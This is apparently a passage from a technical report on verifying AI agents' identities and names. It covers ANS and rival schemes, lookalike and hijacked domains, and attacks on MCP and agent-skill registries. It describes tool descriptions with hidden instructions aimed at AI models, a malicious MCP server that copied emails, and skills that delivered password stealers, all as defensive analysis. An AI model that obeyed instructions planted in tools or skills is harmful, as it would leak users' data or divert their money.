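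However, the right LEI is weak evidence unless somebody has checked that it belongs to the applicant. LEIs are public, so the thief could copy the supplier's into the registration of supplier-payments.example. The ANS draft mentions a separate check of the organisation's identity "when applicable" but sets out no procedure for it. The payment agent therefore needs the supplier's correct LEI from an independent source, and a statement from someone it trusts that the organisation with that LEI controls the domain. A certificate that names a legal organisation could help provide that statement, if the CA checked the organisation's authority as well as its existence.

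A verified LEI would stop the simple lookalike attack, because the thief could not prove a connection with the supplier. It would help less if the thief set up a real company with a similar name and obtained a genuine LEI for it. The LEI would then correctly identify the thief's company, and the buyer would still have to notice that it was the wrong one.

### Where ANS depends on its operators

The Agent Name Service (ANS) divides the work among separate services so that a break-in at one does not automatically compromise the others. The log rejects entries the registration authority (RA) has not signed, and each entry identifies the RA system that handled it. If attackers take over one of those systems, auditors can find every registration that system handled.

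Courtney and colleagues concede that this protection fails if the operators of the RA and the log collude, and one company may run both. That company could log a false registration for billing.supplier.example and produce a valid proof that it is in the log. To fool a Gold client, it would still need a matching public certificate and DNS record. An incoming call is easier to fake, because the agent that receives it checks the caller's identity certificate against the private CA. If the same company also runs that CA, it could issue an identity certificate for any agent it wanted to impersonate.

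The main proposed remedy is to publish regular summaries of the log on a distributed ledger that neither operator controls, so that the operators could no longer secretly rewrite or backdate entries. A registration that was false from the beginning would still go into the next summary, but the supplier could discover it by watching the log for its own domain. A second remedy is for an agent to register with one company's RA and use another company's log, which becomes possible only when several organisations run these services and clients accept them.

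All three checks can depend on DNS, so someone who takes over supplier.example's DNS may be able to obtain a new certificate, replace the fingerprint and register as the domain's new operator.

ANS makes this worse by requiring the RA to revoke an address's active registration when a different provider registers an agent there. This is sensible if the supplier has sold its domain, but after a hijacking the RA would revoke the real supplier's registration and approve the thief's. The log would preserve evidence of the change, but the payment might already have gone through.

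Monitoring services are supposed to catch other unauthorised changes by comparing an agent's live DNS records with its log entry. The draft gives them up to 24 hours to notice a DNS change. The RA must not act on a report from just one monitor, since a malicious monitor could file false reports against a competitor. Once enough monitors agree and the RA has confirmed the problem, it can first tell discovery services to hide the agent, which it can reverse, unlike revocation. These safeguards reduce wrongful removals but also give an attacker more time.

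### From the 2025 paper to the Linux Foundation

In the original design, described in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) by four of the April 2026 draft's five authors, the RA was also supposed to validate the legal entity behind an agent. Names had six parts, including the agent's capability and provider. The April draft reduced the name to three parts and made control of a domain the only compulsory check on the owner. It also introduced the pair of certificates and replaced the earlier, less specific plan for protecting the registry's records with a transparency log.

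These changes make registration easier to automate, because software can check a domain in seconds, while checking a company may require documents and human judgment. They also leave relying parties with more to check. The payment agent should have been able to learn something about the company from a successful registration under the 2025 design, but under the April draft it may learn only about the domain.

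On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over ANS with the support of eleven organisations. The specification now consists of seven documents covering naming, registration, DNS, the log, monitoring and authentication between agents. They still base identity on domain control. The foundation calls the specification "formalized" in its announcement, but the project's own website still describes the documents as drafts under active development. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives their version numbers as 0.1.0 or 0.2.0.

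The main technical change since April is to ANS's DNS records. The April draft had its own record for finding an agent, which could exist alongside those of DNS-AID, the discovery design that uses SVCB. Rudra (2026) reports in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that ANS now uses the DNS-AID format for its main records and adds one record that points to the log entry. Operators who want both discovery and identity no longer have to publish the same details in two formats. AGNTCY's directory can also check an agent's ANS identity.

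GoDaddy employees hold three of the five initial seats on the project's steering committee. The project must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

According to CircleID, a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that the reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration. But in mid-June, the readme of GoDaddy's *ans* (2026) described a program that made real digital signatures and real proofs that an entry was in the log, and a separate tool that could verify both offline.

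The checks before the signature were less complete. By default, the program created its own CAs and its DNS check accepted any records. The developers had not yet connected a real domain check. A tester could therefore register an agent under someone else's domain and receive validly signed proof of the false registration. Such defaults are common in software meant for local testing, and GoDaddy's live registry does check domains. But anyone who builds a public registry from this code has to replace the defaults first, because a client that looks only at the signature cannot tell whether the operator did so.

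### Signed records and signed requests

Other proposals, such as DNSid, tie an agent to its owner without ANS's registration process. DNSid comes from Identity Digital, a company that runs domain endings. In September 2026, Identity Digital moved the project into a new company called Known. According to CircleID, the domain owner publishes one signed text record in DNS under the label _dnsid. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* explains that DNSid should let others trace the party responsible for an agent even after the agent's key changes or the domain is sold. This would help someone investigating an old transaction, because the domain may have had a different owner at the time. But the owner's signature alone cannot prove that the owner is the company it claims to be.

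Groundmark, a proposal from Mark Jeftovic and Elliot Noss, the former head of the domain company Tucows, adds an outside check on the operator. The agent signs each request with its private key. The operator publishes the public key in a DNS text record, and DNSSEC protects that record against forgery. A separate identity service confirms the details about the operator and must disclose how it checked them. Noss sees this disclosure as the main difference from rival proposals.

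Disclosure would help the payment agent, because a check against a company register deserves more weight than a reply from an email address. Groundmark has no central RA, but its users still have to decide which identity services to trust. It also relies on DNSSEC, which rules out most domains as they are currently set up.

Web Bot Auth addresses the narrower problem of how a website can recognise an automated visitor. The design grew out of work at the internet company Cloudflare, and an IETF working group took it up in 2025. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed address on its domain. With each request, the agent sends a signature, the file's address, the key's identifier and the signature's expiry time. The website downloads the file, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

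The signature covers the name of the website the agent is visiting, so a dishonest site cannot reuse it to pose as the agent elsewhere. It need not cover the content of the request, such as an invoice. The encrypted connection protects the invoice in transit, but the signature does not prove afterwards what the invoice contained unless the operator also signs a hash of it. A valid signature connects the request to a domain, but the website has to identify the company or person behind that domain by other means.

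| Design | What is signed | Who signs | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS v2 | Two certificates and the log entry | A public CA, a private CA, the RA and the log operator | A domain and a version, plus a legal entity if the operator adds an LEI |
| DNSid | A DNS record | The domain's owner | A domain and the party responsible for the agent |
| Groundmark | Each request | The agent, while an identity service confirms the operator's details | A domain and the operator behind it |
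| Web Bot Auth | Each request | The agent, with its operator's key | A domain |

The amount of identification needed depends on its purpose. The payment agent must identify the company that will receive $50,000, so a domain is enough only if the supplier is already known to own it. WorkOS needed to reach the person responsible for an agent while it was still making requests. A domain with a working contact address could have made that possible, even without the researcher's name. The researcher might not have had an LEI, because private individuals cannot get one.

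## Lookalike names and bulk registration

Most designs for identifying agents start from a domain name, and registrars sell domain names to whoever asks first. The thief in the payment example could buy supplier-payments.example for a few dollars without showing any connection to the supplier. The domain industry has dealt with abuse of open registration for more than 25 years. A small charge ended one kind of abuse within a year, but criminals still register hundreds of thousands of names a year for fraud.

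### Disputes over brand names

Cybersquatting means registering a domain to profit from someone else's brand, for instance by selling the name to the brand's owner or luring away its customers. In 1999 ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), a procedure that the World Intellectual Property Organization, or WIPO, had designed. Anyone who registers a name under .com or another generic ending has to accept the procedure, and several country endings, including .ai, use it too. A trademark owner who files a complaint must prove three things:

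1. The domain is identical or confusingly similar to the owner's trademark.
2. The domain's holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the domain in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

A business already known by the name can therefore keep its domain, even without a trademark of its own. The holder has 20 days to respond, and a panel of one or three experts usually decides within two months of the complaint. If the complainant wins, the registrar cancels or transfers the domain. A case about one to five domains costs $1,500 with a single panellist. WIPO offers a decision in about a month for $4,000.

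The supplier could probably win supplier-payments.example this way if it had a trademark, but the $50,000 would be gone long before the decision. WIPO reports that in one 2025 case, a domain's holder nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. The thief can also register another lookalike for much less than the $1,500 fee.

WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, only slightly more than the 6,192 it handled in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that decisions across all five UDRP providers fell very slightly that year. In the second quarter of 2026, GigaLaw counted over 11 per cent more decisions than in the same quarter of 2025.

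By comparison, criminals registered about 725,000 of the domains that blocklists added in the year to April 2023. That is more than a hundred domains for each case WIPO now handles in a year. Many of those domains did not imitate a trademark, and one case can cover several domains, but the procedure still deals with only a small part of the problem. It works best for a valuable name that the brand's owner wants back.

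The UDRP would cover an agent's domain but not its name inside an MCP registry, because the publisher of an MCP server has not signed a domain registration contract. A brand owner who finds an impostor in the registry depends on the registry's own rules.

### Five days for free

Registries for generic endings used to give a full refund on any name that a registrar deleted within five days of registering it. Speculators used the refund to register huge numbers of names, see which made money and return the rest. This practice, called domain tasting, became a serious concern in 2006 and 2007, according to *AGP (Add Grace Period) Limits Policy* from the GNSO, the part of ICANN that develops policy for generic endings.

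ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* records what happened when refunds stopped being free. From July 2008, ICANN charged registrars $0.20 for each deletion above a monthly allowance. The allowance was 50 names or 10 per cent of the registrar's net new registrations, whichever was larger. For *R* registrations, *D* deletions and a charge of *c* per excess deletion, the monthly bill was

*c* × max(0, *D* − max(50, 0.1 × (*R* − *D*))).

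A registrar that registered 1,000 names and deleted 300 had 700 net registrations and an allowance of 70 free deletions. It paid $46 for the other 230. In April 2009 a permanent policy raised the charge to at least $6.75 per deletion, roughly the full price of a name, which increased the same registrar's bill to at least $1,552.50.

Registrars deleted 17,668,750 names within the refund period in June 2008, the last month before the charge. They deleted 2,785,605 in July, 84 per cent fewer than in June, and 58,218 in April 2009, 99.7 per cent fewer than in June. ICANN (2010) described the results as sustained. There was no comparison group, but the drop in the first month of the charge was so steep that another cause is unlikely.

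Twenty cents made such a difference because tasters deleted almost every name they registered. If we ignore the allowance, a taster who tried 100 names to find one worth keeping would have paid nothing for the 99 rejects in June 2008, $19.80 in July 2008 and at least $668.25 in April 2009. An ordinary registrar, with a few mistakes to correct each month, stayed within the allowance and paid nothing.

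### What attracts phishers

Phishers, who imitate banks and other trusted organisations to steal passwords and money, need a steady supply of new domains because registrars and blocklists keep disabling the old ones. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN, examines why phishers favour certain registrars and domain endings.

The team began with 534,000 phishing addresses that three blocklists had recorded between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude hacked websites, it kept only domains that were at most 90 days old when they appeared on a blocklist and that a registrar or registry disabled within the following month. After the team matched these with data on registrars' prices and services, 14,474 phishing domains from 31 registrars remained. The team also sampled about 15,400 harmless domains.

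The main model predicts the number of phishing domains for each pair of registrar and ending, such as GoDaddy and .com:

expected number = exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₄*x*₁₄).

Each *x* is a feature, such as the size of a discount, and each *b* is that feature's weight, estimated from the data. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the expected number of phishing domains by *e* to the power of its weight. The weight for the discount, in dollars, is 0.40, and *e*^0.40 is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount is associated with 49 per cent more phishing domains.

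| Feature of the registrar or ending | Associated change in phishing domains |
|---|---:|
| Software can register domains or open accounts automatically | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Checks email or phone before purchase | −70% |
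| Accepts bank transfers | −74% |
| Free website certificates | −81% |

The study's abstract applies the 49 per cent figure to any one-dollar cut in fees, but in the model it applies only to discounts. The figure for the price itself is much smaller, which matters to a registry setting its prices.

These figures are associations and may not be causal. The last row is the clearest example, since free certificates should help phishers, if anything. Registrars offered them with only 235 of the phishing domains, so a few sellers may account for the result. The figure for free hosting has the same weakness, because registrars offered it with only 254. The model also doesn't include registrar size, and a large registrar with an automated interface may sell more names to everyone, including phishers.

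A second model partly addresses this problem by comparing phishing domains with harmless ones. In this comparison, each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3 per cent, and restrictions lowered them by 19 per cent. Phishing domains were cheaper on average, at $4.71 against $8.62, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). But price made no clear difference once the model accounted for the other features. Low prices attract honest customers too, but discounts and lax rules appeal somewhat more to phishers.

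How quickly registrars took domains down was almost unrelated to which registrars phishers used. Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 phishing domains to registrars, and these stayed up for an average of 70 minutes after appearing on a blocklist, compared with 61 minutes for domains the team had not reported. The true averages are probably longer, because the sample excluded domains that stayed up for more than a month, but even an hour can be enough to collect passwords.

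The team also tried to add facebook-login-page and office365-my-account to registrars' shopping carts. Only two registrars blocked the names. Another suggested using facebook-login-page.company for an official Facebook login page.

Strict rules can push abuse to other domain endings. Spammers moved when China's .cn registry demanded documents and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10, according to a study that Nosyk and colleagues cite. Yet ICANN still counts .cn among the most abused endings, while Denmark's .dk, which also checks identity, has little abuse. How well a registry checks identity seems to matter as much as whether it does.

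### What registrars must do

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required a registrar to act promptly when it has good evidence that someone is using one of its domains for abuse. A registry operator must at least pass the evidence to the registrar. ICANN's *Advisory* limits "DNS abuse" to malware, botnets (networks of infected computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting users to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. It defines phishing as tricking someone into revealing sensitive information, so a false invoice that only asks for money may fall outside the duty, even though it would cost the payment agent's company $50,000.

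Registrars have no fixed deadline to act. In one of ICANN's examples, a registrar takes two business days to suspend a five-day-old domain that shows a bank's login page. In another, someone is phishing from city.autobrand.tld, which is part of a car dealership's established domain. The registrar can suspend only autobrand.tld as a whole, which would cut off the company's email and every other branch, so it asks the company to remove the page. Similarly, if a platform hosted thousands of customers' agents under one domain, the platform would have to remove a malicious agent itself, because the registrar could not do so without disconnecting all the others.

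ICANN's enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 domains and disable 328 phishing sites in the first two months, according to ICANN (2024). In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations and sent formal breach notices to a registry operator and a registrar. These figures exclude what registrars did without ICANN's prompting, so they are a poor measure of the total effect.

Under the 2024 duties, a registrar that finds one malicious domain does not have to check the customer's other domains, a gap that benefits bulk buyers. ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025) identified this gap and, citing INFERMAL, new customers' unrestricted use of automated registration. In December 2025 the GNSO's council started a policy process on each issue.

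Only the process on related domains has produced a draft. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, would require a registrar with evidence against one domain to check others linked to it, for example through the same account, similar names or shared servers. The rule would not apply to hacked domains. The draft also warns registrars not to assume that customers who share a reseller or privacy service are the same person. An attacker could still spread names across several registrars, since each would check only its own customers. The rule would become binding only after a final report and approval by the GNSO's council and ICANN's board.

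The GNSO's council will start the process on automated registration when it judges the time right, so there is still no new rule on the feature with the largest figure in INFERMAL. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) sets out reviews that can begin without a complaint, aimed at the registrars and registries where abuse is most concentrated.

### Lookalikes in agent registries

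MCP servers have the same naming problem. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 entries from six registries in June and July 2025. On npm, they found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" and "-mcp-server". In about four-fifths of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Two developers can each write an honest tool for the same service, so these packages could be confused with each other but are not necessarily impostors.

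Four of the six registries only list links, nearly all of them to code on GitHub. Of the 52,539 links, 212 led to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 used the old names of renamed accounts, and whoever claimed one of those names could put different code behind the link. Together these are about one per cent of the links. Li and Gao showed that the account names were available but did not show that attackers had taken any of them.

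They also searched 44,499 tools for hidden instructions to the AI model. They found 14 tools with malicious descriptions, most of which looked like demonstrations, and two suspicious error messages. The search covered only servers written in Python and only descriptions with a section headed "important", so it could easily have missed subtler attacks.

UpGuard (2026), a security company that sells protection against brand impersonation, searched unverified servers for 43 brand names taken from verified ones. It found between three and 15 unverified servers for each official one. These made up 10 to 16 per cent of all servers in the registries it studied. Nine servers used the name of the business software HubSpot, for example, and only one of them came from HubSpot. But a developer who builds an honest connector to HubSpot will naturally put "HubSpot" in its name, and UpGuard did not show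 that any of the lookalikes was malicious.

More worryingly, UpGuard also found misspelled names of MCP servers in a set of 18,000 public settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Most differed from the correct names only in capitalization, but some were the kind of typo that lookalike names exploit.

Automatic scanners produce much more alarming numbers. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than half of them running, to test their behaviour as well as read their code. Existing scanners rated 96.89 per cent of servers as risky, so a registry that removed every server with an alert would have almost nothing left. Different scanners often disagreed about the same server, and when the team checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Even a correct alert may point to an honest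 developer's mistake.

### Confirmed attacks

The npm package postmark-mcp, an unofficial Postmark server, secretly copied users' emails. Its publisher added the malicious line of code in version 1.0.16, in September 2025, so a scan on the day of the first release would have found nothing wrong. The security firm Koi Security discovered the change. npm had counted about 1,600 downloads, but that figure includes automated downloads and is not a count of victims.

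Attackers used bulk publication against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent whose users can add "skills", packages of instructions and code. In early February 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and identified 341 (12 per cent) as malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. These skills presented password-stealing software as a prerequisite that users had to install, and some were named with misspellings of "ClawHub". The 12 per cent figure therefore reflects how much one group could publish more than how many publishers were dishonest.

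### Where the causes match

ClawHub let anyone publish for free from a GitHub account that was at least a week old. The cheapest phishing domain in INFERMAL cost $0.78, so an attacker could publish hundreds of skills for less than the price of one domain. Domain tasting offered the same economic advantage before July 2008, when someone could try a very large number of names and lose nothing on the failures.

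Automation is harder to restrict, because honest developers depend on it. According to SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries*, many publishers let their build software add new entries to the official MCP Registry automatically, which fills it with duplicates. Banning automated publishing would inconvenience these developers, much as banning registrars' interfaces would inconvenience large domain owners. It would be better to check new publishers before giving them automated access, as some registrars now do with new customers.

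The checks on publishers are also too narrow to stop lookalikes. The official registry confirms control of a GitHub account or a domain, yet SafeDep finds lookalike names there. Smithery, a commercial registry, marks servers from verified companies with a badge, but only 8 per cent of the 847 servers that UpGuard sampled had one, so users can infer very little from a missing badge. GitHub's own registry accepts only established providers and had just 57 entries.

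Slow takedown does more damage with software than with domains. A phishing site stops working for everyone within hours of a registrar suspending its domain, but copies of a malicious package keep running on users' computers after npm deletes it. Unlike a domain registrar, a software registry therefore needs a way to warn people who installed a malicious version. A server that runs on its operator's own machines is more like a website, since blocking its address protects existing users too.

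### What 10,000 identities cost

The table compares how five rules would affect an attacker who wants 10,000 throwaway names in an agent registry and an honest developer who wants three. Under the last rule, the registry takes a $10 deposit per name and returns it after 90 days unless it has removed the name for abuse. For this rule, the comparison is based on the assumption that the registry catches 90 per cent of the attacker's names in that time.

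| Rule | Attacker with 10,000 names | Developer with three names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free and immediate | $0 | $0 |
| $0.20 per name | $2,000 | $0.60 |
| $6.75 per name | $67,500 | $20.25 |
| Free, with a seven-day wait | $0 and a week's delay | $0 and a week's delay |
| $10 deposit | $90,000 lost, $100,000 needed at the start | $30 tied up for 90 days |

Whether a fee deters an attacker depends on how much money each name brings in. If the average is 50 cents, an attacker who registers 10,000 names makes $3,000 when the fee is $0.20 but loses $62,500 when it is $6.75. Fees therefore work well against spam and mass-produced lookalikes, provided the attacker is not paying with stolen cards. They hardly affect the thief in the payment example, who needs only one name and could buy 7,407 at the higher price with the proceeds of one $50,000 fraud.

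A one-week waiting period barely slows an attacker, who can register names in advance. An attacker who uses up 10,000 names in 30 days needs about 333 a day, and so must keep about 2,300 in the queue. The wait is useful only if someone checks the queue, where hundreds of similar names from one source would stand out. It also delays honest developers by a week each time, which could be serious if the new entry fixes a security hole.

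The deposit comes closest to charging only the attacker, but it relies on the registry to judge abuse correctly. Scanners are often wrong, and a developer could lose the deposit over a false alarm, so a person should review each case before the registry keeps the money.

The effect of a registration fee also depends on what the registry counts as a name. ANS requires a new registration for every change to an agent's code. If it charged $6.75 each time, a developer who updated three agents every week would pay $1,053 a year, and the fee would discourage security fixes. Charging once per domain or publisher would avoid this.

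A free allowance for small developers would be easy to abuse if accounts were easy to open. ICANN's free allowance worked against domain tasting, but it went to registrars, which have to pass a demanding accreditation process, so a speculator could not easily create more of them. If an agent registry gave 50 free names to every account and let software open accounts, the attacker could get all 10,000 names free with 200 accounts.

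## Hijacked, expired and stale names

A lookalike such as supplier-payments.example belongs to the wrong person from the start, but even the real supplier.example, correctly registered by the supplier, can lead to an attacker. The attacker can forge the answer to a lookup, break into the account that controls the domain, take over an abandoned service that the domain's records still point to, or buy the domain after it lapses. In each case, the payment agent uses the correct name from the supply contract and still reaches the attacker.

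### Forged answers

A resolver puts a random 16-bit number in each query and accepts the first matching reply that repeats it. An attacker who cannot see the query has to guess the number from 65,536 (2¹⁶) possibilities and deliver a forged reply before the real one arrives. Guessing the number takes 32,768 attempts on average, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). If the forgery succeeds, the resolver stores it and passes it on to all its users until it expires, which is called cache poisoning.

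Stored answers once protected resolvers too. If an attacker's forged reply for www.supplier.example arrived after the real one, the attacker had to wait for the stored address to expire before trying again. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way around the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for names that do not exist, such as 1.supplier.example and 2.supplier.example. The resolver has no stored answer for these names, so each query gives the attacker another chance to get a forged reply in before the real one. A forged reply that arrives first refers the resolver to the attacker's server for all of supplier.example.

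Some resolvers also sent every query from the same port, a 16-bit number that identifies the program that should receive the reply. In July 2008, makers of DNS software released updates that picked a random port for each query. An attacker then had to guess both numbers, which gives 2¹⁶ × 2¹⁶ = 2³², or about 4.3 billion combinations, though slightly fewer in practice because some ports are unavailable.

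Suppose an attacker gets *k* = 100 forged replies in before each real one and starts 20 races a second. With *N* possible combinations, the chance of at least one success in *n* races is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ.

When *N* is 65,536, the chance reaches one half after 454 races, or 23 seconds, but when *N* is 2³², it takes nearly 30 million races, or about 17 days of constant traffic. That gives the resolver's operator time to notice. Random ports make poisoning much harder but not impossible, and a router that rewrites port numbers can undo some of the gain. *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), by ISC, the maker of the DNS software BIND, calls DNSSEC "the only full solution".

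### Stolen accounts

An attacker who can edit a domain's real records does not need to forge anything. In April 2019, Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues at Cisco's research group Talos described such a campaign, which they named Sea Turtle. Since about January 2017, the attackers had compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. Their main targets were foreign ministries, military and intelligence bodies and energy companies in the Middle East and North Africa. To reach these targets, the attackers also broke into internet providers, registrars and one registry. Talos was highly confident that a state was behind the campaign.

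The attackers typically changed the record that names a domain's DNS servers, so that resolvers sent their queries to a server the attackers ran. That server returned the address of a machine that imitated the target's login page. Control of the records also let the attackers obtain a valid certificate from a CA, so browsers showed the usual padlock. The machine copied each user's password and forwarded the user to the real service, and the only sign of trouble was a short delay. A hijack lasted from a few minutes to a few days.

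Even Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports the core of DNS, briefly lost control of its own internal DNS after a break-in at its registrar.

On 22 January 2019, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, *ED 19-01*, because tampering with DNS records had affected several federal agencies' domains. The directive gave agencies ten business days to check their DNS records, change the passwords of every account that could edit them, and add a second login factor to those accounts. Agencies also had to watch public certificate logs for certificates they had not requested.

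A second login factor protects the owner's account, but it doesn't help if attackers break into the registrar itself. Adamitis and colleagues therefore recommend a registry lock, which requires confirmation through a separate channel before anyone can change the domain's records. A few months after the group was exposed, Adamitis reported in *Sea Turtle keeps on swimming* that it had regrouped with new infrastructure.

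### Records that outlive a service

Companies often point part of their domain at an outside service and forget to remove the DNS record when they stop using it. ThreatDown's *Check your DNS! Abandoned domains used to bypass spam checks* describes one case. MSN had made marthastewart.msn.com an alias for a separate domain, msnmarthastewartsweeps.com. It later stopped paying for that domain but left the alias in place. Criminals bought the lapsed domain and listed their own machines in its DNS records as permitted email senders. The alias made that list apply to marthastewart.msn.com too, so their spam passed the check for whether a server may send mail for that name.

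The security company Guardio (2024) found a campaign that used this trick and named it SubdoMailing. The campaign used roughly 8,800 domains and more than 13,000 subdomains to send about five million emails a day, according to SecurityWeek's *Domains once owned by major firms*.

The abandoned resource can also be a rented IP address. In November 2026, researchers at the security company Intruder took over five subdomains of the US Treasury for about $3 each (Ahmed, *Researchers Take Over 5 US Treasury Subdomains for About $3 Each*, 2026). Old DNS records still pointed to IP addresses that Amazon's cloud service had since reassigned. Federal agencies had audited their DNS records under CISA's directive less than eight years earlier, but an audit cannot catch records that go stale afterwards. CircleID's *From Forgotten to Exploited* says that AI-assisted searches make abandoned resources easier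 to find, and recommends continuous monitoring.

In the attack known as Sitting Ducks, criminals take over a domain's whole set of records. KrebsOnSecurity (2024), a security news site, lists three conditions:

1. The owner uses a DNS provider other than the registrar.
2. The provider's servers have no records for the domain, for instance because the owner stopped paying for the DNS service but kept renewing the domain.
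3. The provider lets a customer claim a domain without proving ownership.

An attacker then opens an account with the provider, claims the domain and writes new records, without accessing the owner's registrar account. One hijacked domain was anti-phishing.org, which the Anti-Phishing Working Group had registered in 2003.

Researchers estimated in July 2024 that about a million domains were vulnerable and that criminals had hijacked at least 30,000 since 2019. That November, Infoblox's *DNS predators hijack domains to supply their attack infrastructure* reported 800,000 vulnerable domains, about 70,000 of them hijacked. According to SecurityWeek, the number of known hijackings rose partly because of a closer search, and Infoblox, a DNS security company, warned that its monitoring was still limited.

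Providers and domain owners can each reasonably blame the other. The founder of DNSMadeEasy, one of the providers that attackers used, told KrebsOnSecurity that a firm that is not the registrar cannot tell who owns a domain, and that owners should not point domains at services they do not control. But some providers prevent the attack by assigning each new claim a random set of name servers. The domain works only after the customer enters those names at the registrar, which an attacker cannot do without access to the registrar account.

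Agents will create more of these records. A supplier that rents its billing agent from a platform may point billing.supplier.example at that platform. If it cancels the contract before deleting the record, another customer of the platform may be able to claim the name. The supplier should delete the record first and keep the service running until resolvers' stored copies expire.

### Domains that lapse

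Anyone can buy an expired domain name once the old owner's chance to recover it has passed. Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. That is nearly 12 million in six months. Not all of these are attacks, because many buyers simply want a good name.

The new owner of an expired domain also gets the traffic that other systems still send to it. The Hacker News' *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (2026) describes a domain that once belonged to a content delivery network, a service that supplies files to other websites. Some CAs kept querying an expired server name when they checked applicants for .mobi certificates.

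The SubdoMailing group systematically searched for useful expired names. It typically registered several dozen a day, with a record of 72 in one day in June 2023, according to Kaspersky's *How spammers exploit hijacked corporate domains*.

### What DNSSEC can stop

DNSSEC's chain of signatures starts with the root's public key, which the resolver's software already contains. To check the address of www.example.com, the resolver follows the same path as the lookup:

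1. The root signs a record containing a hash of .com's public key. The resolver checks the signature and compares the hash with the key that .com presents.
2. The .com registry signs a record containing a hash of example.com's key, and the resolver repeats the comparison.
3. The owner of example.com signs the address record, and the resolver checks it with the key from the previous step.

An attacker who guesses the query's number and port still cannot produce the owner's signature. An unsigned answer also fails, because the registry has published a hash for example.com. The hash shows that the domain uses DNSSEC, so the resolver rejects any answer for it that lacks a signature.

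The registrar passes the hash to the registry, so someone who breaks into the owner's registrar account can replace it with the hash of a different key, or delete it and turn DNSSEC off for the domain.

| Failure | Does DNSSEC stop it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Forged answer | Yes, if the owner signs and the resolver checks | Random ports |
| Stolen registrar account | No, because the attacker can change the hash | Registry lock, a second login factor, watching certificate logs |
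| Alias or address left pointing at an abandoned service | No, because the owner's signature on the old record is genuine | Deleting the record before cancelling the service |
| Domain claimed at a DNS provider (Sitting Ducks) | Usually, because the attacker cannot match the hash at the registry | Proof of ownership at the provider |
| Lapsed domain | No, because the new owner can sign with a new key | Renewal, and checks for a change of owner |

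DNSSEC protects a lookup only when the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks the signatures. Bucknall and colleagues estimate that fewer than one domain in ten uses DNSSEC. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, found in the mid-2020s that about a third of internet users had resolvers that check signatures. If those two shares were independent, DNSSEC would protect at most about three in every hundred user-domain pairs.

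An owner who adopts DNSSEC early protects only a minority of visitors, and resolver operators gain little from checking signatures until more owners sign. The owner also risks an outage. Signatures expire, and changing a key requires a matching change at the registry. If the owner lets a signature expire or mishandles a key change, resolvers that check signatures refuse to return any address, and their users can't reach the website or its email. Random ports had already made forgery difficult, so many owners could reasonably see an outage as the greater danger.

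Quantum-resistant signatures may make DNSSEC even harder to adopt. Engineers want to replace today's signature methods before quantum computers can break them, but CircleID's *IETF 127* reports that the smallest signature under ML-DSA, a standard chosen for this purpose, takes 2,420 bytes. That is almost twice the 1,232 bytes recommended for a whole DNS answer. One alternative reduces the overhead but makes the system more complex. Agent designs that require DNSSEC, such as Verisign's AIDISCA record, would face the same problem.

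### When an agent's domain changes hands

Suppose a haulage firm runs a booking agent at quotes.haulier.example. The firm has no disputes for three years, so a reputation service gives the domain a high score. The firm then closes and stops paying for haulier.example, and a thief buys it. A company that needs a haulier looks up the domain and sees a high score based on the old firm's conduct.

Criminals already choose domains for their reputations. A group that Infoblox calls Vacant Viper has hijacked an estimated 2,500 domains a year since December 2019, selecting those with reputations good enough to get past security products. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (October 2026) described attackers who gained access to government and school domains and used the domains' standing to promote illegal gambling sites in search results.

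The table shows how the thief fares against the defences in ANS and in DNSid, which keeps a signed history of who is responsible for an agent. The haulier's ANS registration is assumed to run from 5 March to 5 October, as in the ANS draft's example.

| Defence | When it takes effect | Time left to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| ANS: repeated domain check | At renewal or a new version | 126 days |
| ANS: monitoring of DNS records | When records differ from the log | Up to 24 hours to notice, plus time for monitors to agree and the RA to confirm |
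| ANS: monitoring of the domain's registered holder | When the published holder changes | No stated limit |
| ANS: change of provider | When another provider registers an agent at the address | Until the thief registers |
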